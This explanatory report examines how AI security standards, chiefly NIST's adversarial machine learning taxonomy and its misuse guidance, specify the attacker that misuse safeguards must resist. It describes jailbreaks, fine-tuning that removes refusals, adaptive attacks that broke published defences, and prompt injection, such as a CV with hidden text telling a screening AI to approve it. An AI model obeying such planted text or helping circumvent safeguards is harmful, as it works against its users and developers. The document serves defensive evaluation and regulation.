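# How AI Security Standards and Regulation Specify the Attacker

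## What does it mean to specify an adversary for a misuse safeguard?

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI model to cause harm, such as making a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others surround it, such as filters on what users send and what the model returns, or bans on the accounts of people who keep trying. How well a safeguard works depends on who is trying to get past it. An adversary specification describes that attacker's knowledge, access, resources and goals. Computer security has long used such descriptions, usually called "threat models". Laws, codes, technical standards and company policies on AI now need them too, because they call for safeguards that are "robust", "adequate" or "effective", and those words have no fixed meaning unless the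 attacker is specified.

### What the safeguards are

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe safeguards they expect leading AI companies to use. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below some level.) Their hypothetical developer trains the assistant to refuse, runs one classifier on every request and another on every answer, and checks identities so that banned users can't simply open new accounts. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a ban, and in the worst cases a report to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) and retrains the assistant and the classifiers on them every 24 hours.

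*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, sorts misuse safeguards by what they do. System safeguards prevent harmful behaviour when an attacker can already use the system, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new jailbreaks appear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) also lists capability limitation, which means altering the training or the weights so that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

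Each of these safeguards stops only some people. A ban hurts a user with one account far more than a user with a stock of stolen identities. Refusal training stops people who ask plainly, but models often comply once an adversary rewords the request, according to the draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

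### Why "robust" is incomplete

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. By adapting to each defence and using substantial resources, they raised the success rate above 90% for most of the twelve. Both sets of results can be correct because they measure the success of different attackers.

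In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argued that a claim of robustness without a threat model is often either trivial or impossible to falsify. They were writing about image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes to it. If the attacker may do anything, the claim is trivial to falsify, because the attacker could alter the model's weights directly. If the defender has limits in mind but never states them, the claim is impossible to falsify, because the defender can dismiss any break as something the defence was never meant to stop. An attack that goes outside a defence's stated threat model may show that the defence is of little practical use, but it does not refute the claim.

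An attacker can be specified precisely and still be unrealistic. Much of the image research assumed an attacker who could change each pixel only slightly. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this assumption fits real threats badly, but defended it because it was exact enough to work with. That defence suits research better than regulation, which has to specify an attacker who bears some resemblance to real ones.

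### The parts of a specification

Attacker knowledge of the model and its defences can be complete (white-box), partial (gray-box) or almost nil (black-box). Carlini and colleagues recommend Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography under which the defender assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and the attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets these conditions, but the exact boundary of a content filter probably does not, because a patient user can find it by trial and error.

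Attacker access is what the attacker can use, which may be the chat interface, the programming interface, fine-tuning (further training of the model), or the model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). An attacker may have read a full description of a filter and still have only a chat window, so access differs from knowledge, though researchers often treat it as part of knowledge.

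Attacker resources are the skill, people, time, money and computing power that an attacker can use. It matters to count them separately. For attacks on ciphers, *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) counts computing time separately from the number of messages the attacker sees encrypted, because such messages are typically harder to get than computing time. Similarly, in misuse, anyone can rent computing power, but attackers run out of accounts as the developer bans them. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest measuring bans separately. Their testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds the time each tester would have lost to a ban to that tester's recorded time.

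The attacker's goal is the event that counts as success, which may be a single forbidden answer or a completed attack. NIST points out that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which the model helps with, and may also require physical equipment. A safeguard that lets a few answers through may therefore still prevent a completed attack, even though it has failed if the goal is a single answer.

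The last element of the specification is the failure rate that the developer or regulator will tolerate. No one can promise a rate of zero, so if the specification omits this number, it is unclear what a test result means.

Three recent works show how differently researchers fill in these parts: the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the attack study by Nasr and colleagues, and *SoK* (2026), a systematic study of jailbreak robustness.

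| | Clymer and colleagues | *SoK* | Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whatever users can find, including on social media and black markets | None of the model's internals, or all of them | The design of the defence; none of the model's internals, or all of them |
| Access | The assistant, through its programming interface | Programming interface or full internals, but no fine-tuning and no training data | Text output only, text with probability scores, or full internals |
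| Resources | A novice with under $30,000 who spends more than two weeks | No fixed budget; the attacker tries to save effort | Ample computing power, deliberately without a cap |
| Goal | Large-scale harm along one pathway | Content that violates safety policies | Harmful content, or control of an assistant that serves someone else |
| Tolerated failure | Expected harm up to a threshold T | No fixed rate | No fixed rate |

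A safeguard could satisfy the specification in the first column and fail the one in the last. Nasr and colleagues leave computing power uncapped because they want to know whether a defence works at all, and they would not call a defence secure if a cluster of processors could defeat it in a day. The novice's $30,000 may well cover a day on a rented cluster, so the two attackers differ mostly in skill.

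### The formula

These parts combine into one statement. A safeguard S is robust at level ε against a class A of attackers if no attacker in A reaches goal G with probability above ε:

for every attacker a in A: Pr[a reaches G despite S] ≤ ε

S is the full set of safeguards that a particular user encounters. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends judging safeguards for each major deployment rather than once per model, because a company may offer the same model with different protections to different customers. A is everyone whose knowledge, access and resources stay within the stated limits. G is the goal. Pr is a probability because a model can answer the same request differently on different tries and because attackers' luck varies. ε (epsilon) is the tolerated failure rate, a number between 0 and 1.

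Cryptographers have used a statement of this form for decades. Bellare and colleagues measure the security of an encryption scheme by the greatest advantage over guessing that any adversary can gain with a given amount of time and number of queries. They can then prove an upper limit on that advantage, assuming the cipher inside the scheme is sound. Developers of misuse safeguards have no such proof, so they have to estimate the probability by attacking their own system, which is called red-teaming.

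Red teaming provides weaker evidence, because the formula covers every attacker in A and a red team is only a handful of them. One tester who succeeds more often than ε disproves the claim, but even if every tester fails, a more capable attacker in A could still succeed. Developers try to narrow this gap by testing the safeguard under harder conditions than it would face in real use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the red team extra advantages to make up for the greater effort that a real attacker might put in. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues assumes that the testers are, on average, more competent than the novices they represent.

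The choice of A also determines which other attackers a result applies to. A safeguard that resists a class of attackers resists every smaller class inside it, so one that works against people who know everything about the defence also works against people who know nothing. The reverse is not true, so a developer who picks a narrow class must also argue that attackers outside it do not matter. Clymer and colleagues include this argument in their safety case as a separate claim that the assistant poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices along one pathway. If a well-funded group could use the assistant for the same end, that claim fails, however well the safeguards work against novices.

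ε applies to each attacker, but the public cares about the total across all attackers. With a thousand attackers and ε at one in a thousand, the formula allows one expected success. The threshold T in the safety case is therefore a level of expected harm, and the developer has to estimate how long novices would keep trying as well as how often they would succeed. Attackers also learn from each other. An expert may need weeks to find a universal jailbreak, which turns any forbidden question into one that the model will answer, but a novice may then copy it in a minute. Once the jailbreak is public, the same novice with the same budget is more dangerous, so a specification describes attackers only as of a particular date.

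### Misuse, theft and attacks on users

Official documents often use "AI security" to cover three situations: a user misuses a model, an intruder steals its weights, or a third party attacks someone using it legitimately.

NIST distinguishes misuse from theft with two terms. "Unauthorized use" means that someone with legitimate access uses the model for a forbidden purpose, for instance by jailbreaking it. "Unauthorized access" means that someone without access breaks in. Companies tend to make the same distinction. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve company policies, treats the security of model weights and the safeguards on a deployed model as separate components. The AI Security Institute leaves theft out of its principles for misuse safeguards.

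The separation makes sense because the two attackers need different things. Someone stealing the weights needs intrusion skills or an insider's help, and may never type a prompt. Whoever holds the weights can run the model privately, without filters or an account that could be banned. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the holder can try to train it away. A specification that limits the attacker to a chat window therefore doesn't cover anyone who holds the weights. It depends on the weights staying secure, because if a state steals them and they leak, novices can get them too.

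The distinction between misuse and theft is not always clear. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems describes model extraction, in which an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a working imitation. This is a kind of theft, but the attacker may hold a valid account.

Most attacks on users are prompt injections. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks an AI system to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the system to approve it. The candidate has no access to the system, only to a document that the system will read, and the victim is the recruiter. Nasr and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, in which an outsider works against the user's intent, from a jailbreak, in which the user works against the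 intent of the model's designer.

These attackers call for different remedies. Banning the account would punish the recruiter instead of the candidate. David C recommends limiting what the system may do while it reads material from strangers, which helps the recruiter but does little against a user who wants the model's help with a weapon. So when a developer reports that its model resists attacks, readers need to know which of these attackers it means before comparing the figure with another developer's.

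### Who has to follow the document

A specification is also only as binding as the document that contains it. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator or court can enforce it. In the European Union, two other kinds of document support the AI Act. A code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the Act. A company may decline to sign it, but must then show compliance another way. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

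Voluntary guidelines have no such legal effect. NIST calls its draft on misuse voluntary guidelines and lets organisations meet its objectives however they deem appropriate. A company policy ranks last because the company writes it and can rewrite it. That rank is not fixed, though. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, and according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into its reporting requirements. Such a law can hold a company to the description of the attacker in its own framework, even if the law doesn't describe the attacker.

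Whether a document fixes the attacker thus comes down to three questions:

- Does it name the attacker's knowledge, access, resources and goal?
- Does it set a minimum for them, a floor that a developer may exceed but not undercut?
- Does it bind anyone?

A document can do well on one question and badly on the others. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a dollar figure in its description of the attacker, but it binds nobody. The NIST draft recommends that developers identify the people who might misuse a model and compare their red teams with those people, but it sets no minimum attacker and is voluntary. A statute that required adequate safeguards without specifying an attacker would bind every developer it covered, but each could comply by choosing an attacker its safeguards already stop.

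## How does the NIST taxonomy classify attackers?

NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems in its AI 100-2 series. The March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea et al., 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the model's life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It has no category for the attacker's resources or the failure rate a defender will tolerate. A regulator can use these terms to describe quite precisely what an attacker can observe and modify, but not how strong the attacker is.

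An earlier edition has 2023 in its number, though NIST approved it in January 2024. Hamin (2026) and four co-authors, including Vassilev and Oprea, released a draft of a later edition on 9 November 2026 under the same title, numbered SP 2400-102. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 18 December 2026, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final text. The draft focuses on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions, and has a separate index of attacks on them. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", which stands for Super Intelligence according to NIST's (2026) announcement. The abstract still arranges attacks by goals, capabilities and knowledge, so the basic scheme will probably stay the same.

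### Goals and capabilities

One part of the taxonomy covers predictive AI, such as spam filters and face recognition systems, which assigns labels or scores. Another covers generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. In both parts, Vassilev and colleagues separate attacks on training from attacks on a deployed model. During training, an attacker can poison the data or the model itself. After deployment, an attacker can feed the model altered inputs that it misclassifies, or query it to extract private information.

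For predictive AI there are three goals:

- Availability breakdown: disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to the system.
- Integrity violation: forcing the system to perform badly at its intended task and produce the output the attacker wants.
- Privacy compromise: making the system leak restricted information, which may concern its training data, its weights or its architecture.

These three goals closely match the classic concerns of computer security, with privacy in place of confidentiality. They do not describe a misuser's goal well. When a chatbot explains to its user how to make a weapon, the service stays available and leaks no secrets. One could call the answer an integrity failure, but it does not deceive anyone who relies on the system. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues therefore add a fourth goal, misuse enablement.

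NIST uses "capability" to mean something the attacker controls, not how skilled the attacker is. It lists six capabilities for predictive AI and four for generative AI, and the generative list changed between editions.

| Capability | What it means | Predictive AI | Generative AI, 2023 edition | Generative AI, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | The attacker inserts or changes training examples | Listed | Listed | Listed |
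| Model control | The attacker changes the model's parameters | Listed | – | Listed |
| Testing data control | The attacker alters inputs to the deployed model | Listed | – | – |
| Label limit | The attacker cannot choose the labels on training examples | Listed | – | – |
| Source code control | The attacker changes the code of the learning algorithm | Listed | Listed | – |
| Query access | The attacker sends requests and sees the results | Listed | Listed | Listed |
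| Resource control | The attacker changes documents or web pages that the model will read | – | Listed | Listed |

Label limit is the only one of these capabilities that restricts the attacker. The others are preconditions for attacks. A backdoor attack, in which a hidden pattern in the input triggers behaviour that the attacker planted earlier, usually requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. A defender who removes either kind of control prevents this form of the attack without needing to know who might attempt it.

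Vassilev and colleagues point out that how a company releases a model affects which capabilities attackers have. If the company publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them gets model control. If it offers only a chat window, users get only query access, unless someone steals the weights.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training). Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption. They say researchers study such attacks mainly to test a system against worst-case adversaries and to evaluate defences.

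In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model. They may be able to query it but have no other information about how the developer trained it. Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks "the most practical" because the attacker needs no inside knowledge and goes through interfaces that anyone can use.

Gray-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters, or know the model and its parameters but not the training data. Some researchers assume instead that the attacker has data resembling the training data.

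Real cases support the remark about practicality. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without mathematical optimisation. In another case, US federal prosecutors said a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past a face recognition service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

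But a black-box attacker isn't necessarily weak. Some optimisation methods that need only query access can fool a classifier with fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker can also develop an attack on a different model whose workings are fully visible, then try it on the closed target. Such attacks often transfer, and openly published weights make this approach feasible against commercial language models. The man with the wigs and a research team with an optimiser are both black-box attackers, but a defence that stops one may do nothing against the other.

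The three labels also don't suit tests of misuse safeguards well, because their definitions mostly concern knowledge of the model. An attacker may know exactly how a company's filter works but nothing about the model's weights, as Nasr and colleagues assumed in some of their tests. Under NIST's definitions, this attacker must be gray-box, since the knowledge is neither full nor minimal, but none of the examples of gray-box knowledge mentions the defences. A developer who reports a "black-box" test should therefore also state what the testers knew about the safeguards.

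### Misuse enablement

Vassilev and colleagues define misuse enablement as deliberately circumventing technical restrictions that the owner of a generative system has placed on its use, such as those meant to prevent harmful outputs. The restrictions include refusal training and the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's own. Vassilev and colleagues leave the user's purpose out of the definition because, they say, people use much the same techniques to get around restrictions whatever harm they intend, so the techniques can be classified without listing the harms.

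Under this definition of misuse enablement, the attacker succeeds as soon as a restriction fails, whether or not any harm follows. The owner decides what the restrictions are, so this attack is impossible against a model that has none, however much damage its users do with it. If a regulator required developers only to prevent misuse enablement, it would be holding each company to its own rules.

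The 2023 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) called the fourth goal "abuse" and defined it as repurposing a system's intended use for the attacker's own objectives. The harms it gave as examples were hate speech, media that incites violence, and malicious code. The category also covered outsiders who plant instructions in a web page so that a chatbot will defraud or mislead its user. In one example, researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize.

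The 2025 edition mostly separates attacks through planted text from jailbreaks. It classifies attacks through planted text under availability, integrity and privacy, while misuse enablement mainly covers people trying to get past the developer's restrictions. This improves testing, because a tester can check whether a restriction failed far more easily than whether someone repurposed a system. However, the misuse goal no longer refers to any particular harm, which is what most laws on misuse are about.

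Two routes to misuse matter most for the safeguards discussed here. The first is a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the system's main user and works through query access. NIST defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack meant to circumvent restrictions on outputs. Vassilev and colleagues group the techniques broadly into automated searches for inputs that work, methods that people devise by hand, and the use of one AI model to attack another, which doesn't need a human to refine the attempts. They also note that some users' query access lets them adjust how the model generates its answers or see the probabilities behind them, and either can help an attacker.

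The other route is fine-tuning circumvention, which is further training that removes refusals or other safety measures built into the model. It requires model control, which an attacker can have "through public fine-tuning APIs or openly accessible model weights". The difference between these two kinds of access matters a great deal for safeguards. If a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers, the developer can close the customer's account, inspect the training data and filter what the altered model produces. The developer can do none of this when someone has a copy of the weights. An adversary specification that lists only "model control" doesn't make clear which kind of access the attacker has.

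### An ordinary case

Suppose a member of the public asks a chatbot for help that the developer prohibits, is refused, and then tries other ways of asking until the model complies. The taxonomy classifies this case as follows.

| Dimension | Classification |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Generative AI |
| Stage | Deployment |
| Goal | Misuse enablement (NISTAML.04) |
| Capability | Query access |
| Knowledge | Black-box |
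| Class of attack | Direct prompting, specifically a jailbreak (NISTAML.018) |

The codes come from the index, which numbers attacks and goals so that other documents can cite them. Small changes to the case would change its classification. If the user pays to fine-tune the model, the capability becomes model control. If the user has a detailed description of the filters, the knowledge is arguably gray-box. If the user asks plainly and the model answers, it isn't clear that there has been an attack, because the user circumvented nothing, though the public would presumably still call it misuse.

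The table includes everything the taxonomy specifies, but it still fits very different attackers. It describes both a teenager who pastes in a jailbreak from an online forum and gives up after ten minutes and a state laboratory that assigns fifty chemists to the same chatbot for a year. A safeguard could stop the teenager and fail against the laboratory, and both results would have the same labels.

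### What the categories leave out

The taxonomy's dimensions do not include an attacker's skill, time, money or headcount, but Vassilev and colleagues do consider resources when they discuss defences. They warn that current evaluations may underestimate weaknesses open to "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". They also say that well-resourced attackers can get round query limits meant to prevent the copying of a model.

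This gap is a problem because several of the defences the taxonomy lists, such as bans, identity checks and query caps, work by using up the attacker's accounts and time. Readers cannot tell which attackers these defences would stop without knowing how many accounts and how much time the attackers have.

There are fair reasons for the omission. The taxonomy mainly classifies attacks, and the same attack may come from almost anyone. Figures for skill or cost would also quickly become outdated when software can carry out the attack. The 2023 edition already reported automated methods that needed only dozens of queries for each successful jailbreak.

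The taxonomy also doesn't set a minimum attacker that every system should be able to resist. It comes closest in the part on predictive AI, where Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers need to evaluate defences against "strong adaptive attacks". This requirement concerns the quality of tests, and they don't quantify "strong".

Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a risk tolerance, meaning a level of risk that organisations or society should accept, because it is "highly contextual and specific to applications and use cases". That is reasonable for a document that covers spam filters, medical models and chatbots, since no single figure could suit them all. It is a weaker reason for letting each developer set the tolerance for help with weapons, because the people who would bear the harm had no part in the choice. Vassilev and colleagues do not argue that developers should make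 the final decision. They say they deliberately leave aside how organisations should decide about using AI given the known attacks.

### Adaptive attacks and missing proofs

In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets a particular defence and designs the attack with it in mind. NIST's definition of white-box knowledge includes such attacks. Vassilev and colleagues demand that defences be tested against them because researchers have repeatedly published defences that they had tried only against fairly weak adversaries, and others then broke them. One pair of researchers got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another group circumvented thirteen defences with attacks tailored to each. Vassilev and colleagues want whoever proposes a defence to try to break it too, but they admit that this is often difficult and slow, so people do it badly. They add that results from different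 papers are routinely impossible to compare because the papers rest on different assumptions and methods.

Tests would matter less if developers could prove their defences secure. Vassilev and colleagues contrast AI with cryptography, which they say often relies on algorithms with information-theoretic security, meaning security that holds even against attackers with unlimited computing power. This slightly overstates the security of cryptography, since most ciphers in daily use are secure only against attackers with limited computing power. But the contrast still holds, because most AI defences have no proof of security against either kind of attacker, and people adopt them because they seem to work.

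A few defences do come with proofs. Randomised smoothing averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of an input. For some inputs, this lets a developer prove that no sufficiently small change will alter the answer. The guarantee helps little against jailbreaks, because a user can rewrite the whole request. Differential privacy limits how well an attacker can tell whether a particular record was in the training data. How tight the limit is depends on an adjustable parameter, and smaller values protect better. Organisations often choose large values to keep their results accurate. The 2020 US Census release, for example, used 19.61.

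Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of behaving in an undesired way, some prompt will trigger that behaviour. Training that makes harmful answers rarer but still possible therefore leaves the model open to attack. They also cite a proof that no detector based on a model can block every impermissible output. More recently, NIST (2026) announced a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the incompleteness of mathematics to AI. NIST presents it as support for an approach to security in which developers keep monitoring and updating their systems.

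Vassilev and colleagues defend testing before release on the grounds that a given attacker may not find a prompt that gets past the safeguards, even if one exists. They argue that testing can close off many routes and so raise the difficulty of an attack above "would-be attackers' threshold of effort or capability". This is a good argument, and probably the best one available for safeguards that nobody can prove secure. But it depends on knowing roughly where the threshold lies, and the taxonomy gives no way to record effort.

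### What a regulator can do with it

A shared vocabulary prevents some misunderstandings. Without one, a company may report a "black-box" test in which its testers had read the filter's source code, and a regulator may assume the testers knew nothing about the system. The numbered index also helps. In the slide presentation *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, Vassilev (2025) calls the taxonomy "a foundational standard" and says the index makes it easier for industry to build products that check compliance. But under misuse the index lists only prompt injection, so anyone who wants to cite fine-tuning circumvention has to use its name instead of a number.

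Suppose a regulator used the taxonomy's terms to require that a chatbot resist direct prompting attacks by black-box attackers with query access whose goal is misuse enablement. Every term would have a published definition, but one developer could claim to comply after two interns tested the chatbot for an afternoon, while another could have specialists test it for six months. The rule would also need to specify how skilled the attackers are, how long they may try, how many accounts they have, which harms count and how often they may succeed. The taxonomy has no standard values for any of these.

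The taxonomy has no legal force of its own either. NIST describes it as voluntary guidelines, and a footnote in the 2025 edition states that the document creates no legal standard, requirement or defence. A legislature could adopt the definitions by reference, but it would have to name the edition because the taxonomy changes. Between 2023 and 2025, NIST changed the name and scope of the fourth goal and replaced source code control with model control in the list for generative AI. The 2026 draft may bring further changes.

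Vassilev and colleagues intend the taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides, which could cover what it omits. NIST has written some of these itself, including a cybersecurity profile for AI and draft guidance on misuse (AI 800-1), in which it advises developers to identify their likely attackers.

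## What do government AI institutes advise developers to assume about attackers?

Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models and advise the companies building them. The American, British and Japanese institutes have published voluntary guidance on testing safeguards. The American guidance comes closest to supplying what the NIST taxonomy leaves out, because it treats attackers as people with particular skills, budgets and deadlines.

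That guidance is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, released the second draft in January 2025. It is mainly for developers of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or would with slight changes. NIST argues that the risk of misuse depends on the model, on the motives, resources and constraints of malicious people, and on society's other defences. A developer estimating the risk therefore has to form some view of who those people are.

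### Threat profiles

In Practice 1.2, NIST recommends that developers list threat profiles before training a model, based on the capabilities they expect it to have. A threat profile has four parts: the malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model, and how that use would lead to harm. NIST also recommends breaking the task into a sequence of steps and judging how much the model would help with each one.

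One capability can lead to several profiles. NIST gives the example of a model that automatically finds security flaws in software, which a criminal organisation and a state might use differently. The criminals might want to extort money from hundreds of small firms, while the state might want undetected access to one ministry. A safeguard that looks for large volumes of suspicious activity could catch the criminals but miss the state, and a developer who had described the attackers only as "hackers" would not notice this gap.

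A threat profile doesn't fully specify the adversary. It covers the attackers' goal and some of their access, but its definition doesn't mention what they know or what they can spend. NIST addresses some of this in the next step, Practice 1.3, where the developer estimates the likelihood and impact of harm for each profile. It recommends considering the attackers' motivation, willingness and capacity, and how many there may be.

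NIST also recommends that developers record how they chose the profiles and why they think the list covers enough, though it doesn't say what would count as enough. A company that followed this advice and listed only novices would have to write down its reasons, which a later reviewer could dispute.

The choice of profiles also depends on how NIST measures risk. It counts only marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. A model may add little for a trained scientist with a laboratory, who may be able to make a known pathogen without help, but much more for someone who could not otherwise begin. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but the priorities change as models improve. A model that explains textbook methods mostly helps novices, whereas one that can design something new may help experts most. A developer who reuses an old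 list of profiles could therefore leave out the people a new model helps most. NIST does recommend that developers keep adding profiles as research reveals new risks.

### The red team as a stand-in

Practice 4.2 contains NIST's advice on making a red team a fair substitute for the attacker.

The developer starts by giving the team a clear task, a measure of success and a reason to try hard. The task may be the harmful goal itself or a safer proxy for it. A proxy should be at least as easy as the harmful goal, counting both the difficulty of the task and the obstacles that the safeguards add. A team's failure at an easier proxy is some evidence that the real attack would fail too, but failure is very little evidence if the proxy is harder than the attack.

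The developer then compares the red team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant threat actor. Where the team falls short, NIST suggests making its job easier, for example by giving it more access to the model or dividing a complex task into pieces. If the attacker could spend a year on the problem and the red team has six weeks, the developer might switch off one of the filters for the team or give it the early stages of the attack already completed.

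This is good advice, but NIST doesn't say how much extra access makes up for ten missing months, and it asks for adequate resources only "to the extent possible". Two companies could give their teams very different help and both say they had compensated for the gap.

The advice is firmer on what the team should know. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker could find out, and the developer should state anything the team does not know about the design of the safeguards. The taxonomy's white-box, gray-box and black-box labels do not cover this. NIST also recommends considering what information may become public later. If someone posts a way around a safeguard, the outcome depends on whether the developer hears of it before the public does and how quickly the developer can fix it.

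NIST recommends that developers consider every level of access a threat actor might have, from a limited programming interface to the model's code and parameters, and then find the lowest level at which the red team succeeds. The developer can then report how much access an attacker would need, and readers can compare that with whichever attacker worries them. In most tests, developers instead report whether the safeguard held against a particular assumed attacker. Developers could also report the least time or money a successful attack required, but NIST recommends finding a minimum only for access.

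It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and inside a finished product. The test without safeguards is a useful control, because if a red team can't get dangerous help even from the unprotected model, its failure against the protected one is no evidence that the safeguards work.

NIST advises developers to choose testers for their ability to succeed, which includes subject expertise and independence from the company. It also recommends waiving terms of service and legal liability where these would hold testers back. For each exercise, it says developers should record the goal and the testers' composition, expertise, resources, access and time. This record comes close to an adversary specification, but it describes the testers without stating which attacker they represent or how often the developer would tolerate that attacker succeeding.

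NIST acknowledges that developers may be unable to imitate attackers faithfully. They may be unable to reproduce an attacker's infrastructure or rare expertise, and some tests would be dangerous or unethical, such as making a volatile substance or intimate images of real people. NIST therefore suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may pose afterward. The margin can allow for attackers who have more time, resources and knowledge than the red team, and who keep learning after release. NIST recommends a larger margin for more severe or less certain risks but doesn't specify a size.

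### Chemical and biological attackers

Appendix D, on chemical and biological misuse, has the draft's most specific description of attackers. NIST separates states, which often have many expert scientists, extensive resources and specialised facilities, from non-state actors, who typically lack some of these. It then gives three examples of non-state actors and four dimensions that developers can use to assess any actor's capabilities. NIST lists the actors and dimensions separately, but combining them shows how fully it describes each attacker.

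| Dimension | Organised violent group | Individual scientist | Lone actor or small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific expertise and laboratory experience | Not stated | Advanced, such as a PhD in a relevant field | Limited |
| Time and operational constraints | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ability to acquire materials | Some funding, perhaps access to facilities | Not stated | Limited resources |
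| Ability to access and use AI models | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The empty bottom row matters most for misuse safeguards. It covers building tools around a model, fine-tuning it on private data, stealing its weights and getting past its safeguards. Skill at these tasks has little to do with laboratory skill. For example, a virologist may give up after the first refusal, while a teenager who knows no biology may be very good at jailbreaks. A developer who adopts one of NIST's actors still has to decide how good that actor is at defeating safeguards and how long they will keep trying. Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, give figures for their novice's money and time.

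The three actors also can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. The scientist may know far more than anyone in the violent group but have less money and no helpers. A safeguard that stops one may fail against the other, so a developer can't test against only the "worst" actor and assume the safeguards will stop the rest.

NIST gives more practical advice about uplift studies, which compare what people can achieve with and without a model's help. Participants stand in for attackers, so their expertise should match the threat profile, and researchers should test that expertise rather than rely on self-reports. Participants should also have as much time as the attacker would. If researchers compress a project of several weeks into a few hours, they should shrink the task as well. Some studies might use teams of two or three, because groups may achieve things that individuals can't.

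NIST also suggests paying particular attention to the participants who do best, even when the average improvement is modest. A safeguard has to hold against the most capable attackers in a class, even if most of the class is incompetent. If a developer reports only the average result for twenty novices, readers could miss the one who would have succeeded.

Which attackers a developer plans for also affects its costs. NIST says that developers can manage many chemical and biological risks with basic API restrictions and user checks, which keep out unsophisticated actors. Developers may not need the highest level of security for model weights unless their own assessment identifies sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. This is a reasonable way to match protection to risk, but it also gives a company a financial reason to conclude that its likely attackers are unsophisticated.

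The government, rather than the company, could choose which attackers to assume. In the same appendix, NIST says that US government bodies "can provide organizations with appropriate threat profiles for evaluation purposes". It argues that developers know what their models can do, while the government has sensitive information about threat actors, past incidents and emerging scenarios. This argument is strong because few AI companies can know which violent groups have tried to recruit chemists. If every developer received the same profiles, their test results would also be easier to compare.

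The draft doesn't set up such a system, though. It names no agency to write the profiles and gives no procedure for requesting them, and a developer could ignore any profile it received. Secrecy is another difficulty. NIST suggests publishing broad categories of actors and the dimensions of capability, but it warns that detailed profiles may be suitable only for a limited group. The public might then learn that a safeguard had held against a "lone actor" without learning what that person could do. Withholding the details may be justified to keep them from attackers, but outsiders would have to trust whoever had seen the full profile.

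### Cyber attackers

Appendix E covers a much wider range of people. NIST says developers cannot predict how each hacker will use a model, but also cannot treat all hackers alike. It therefore recommends grouping them by motivation and sophistication, as network defenders already do. The main division is between state-linked hackers and criminals who want money. Developers can divide each group further, for example by separating hackers who write their own tools or use flaws unknown to the software's maker from those who rely on ready-made tools. NIST also mentions political activists, individuals who want to cause harm, and businesses that sell access to hacked systems.

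It distinguishes three ways in which a model could increase the damage:

- Automation lets existing attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources.
- Attainment raises their chance of success, for instance by letting them use more advanced techniques.
- Accessibility lets people attack who previously could not.

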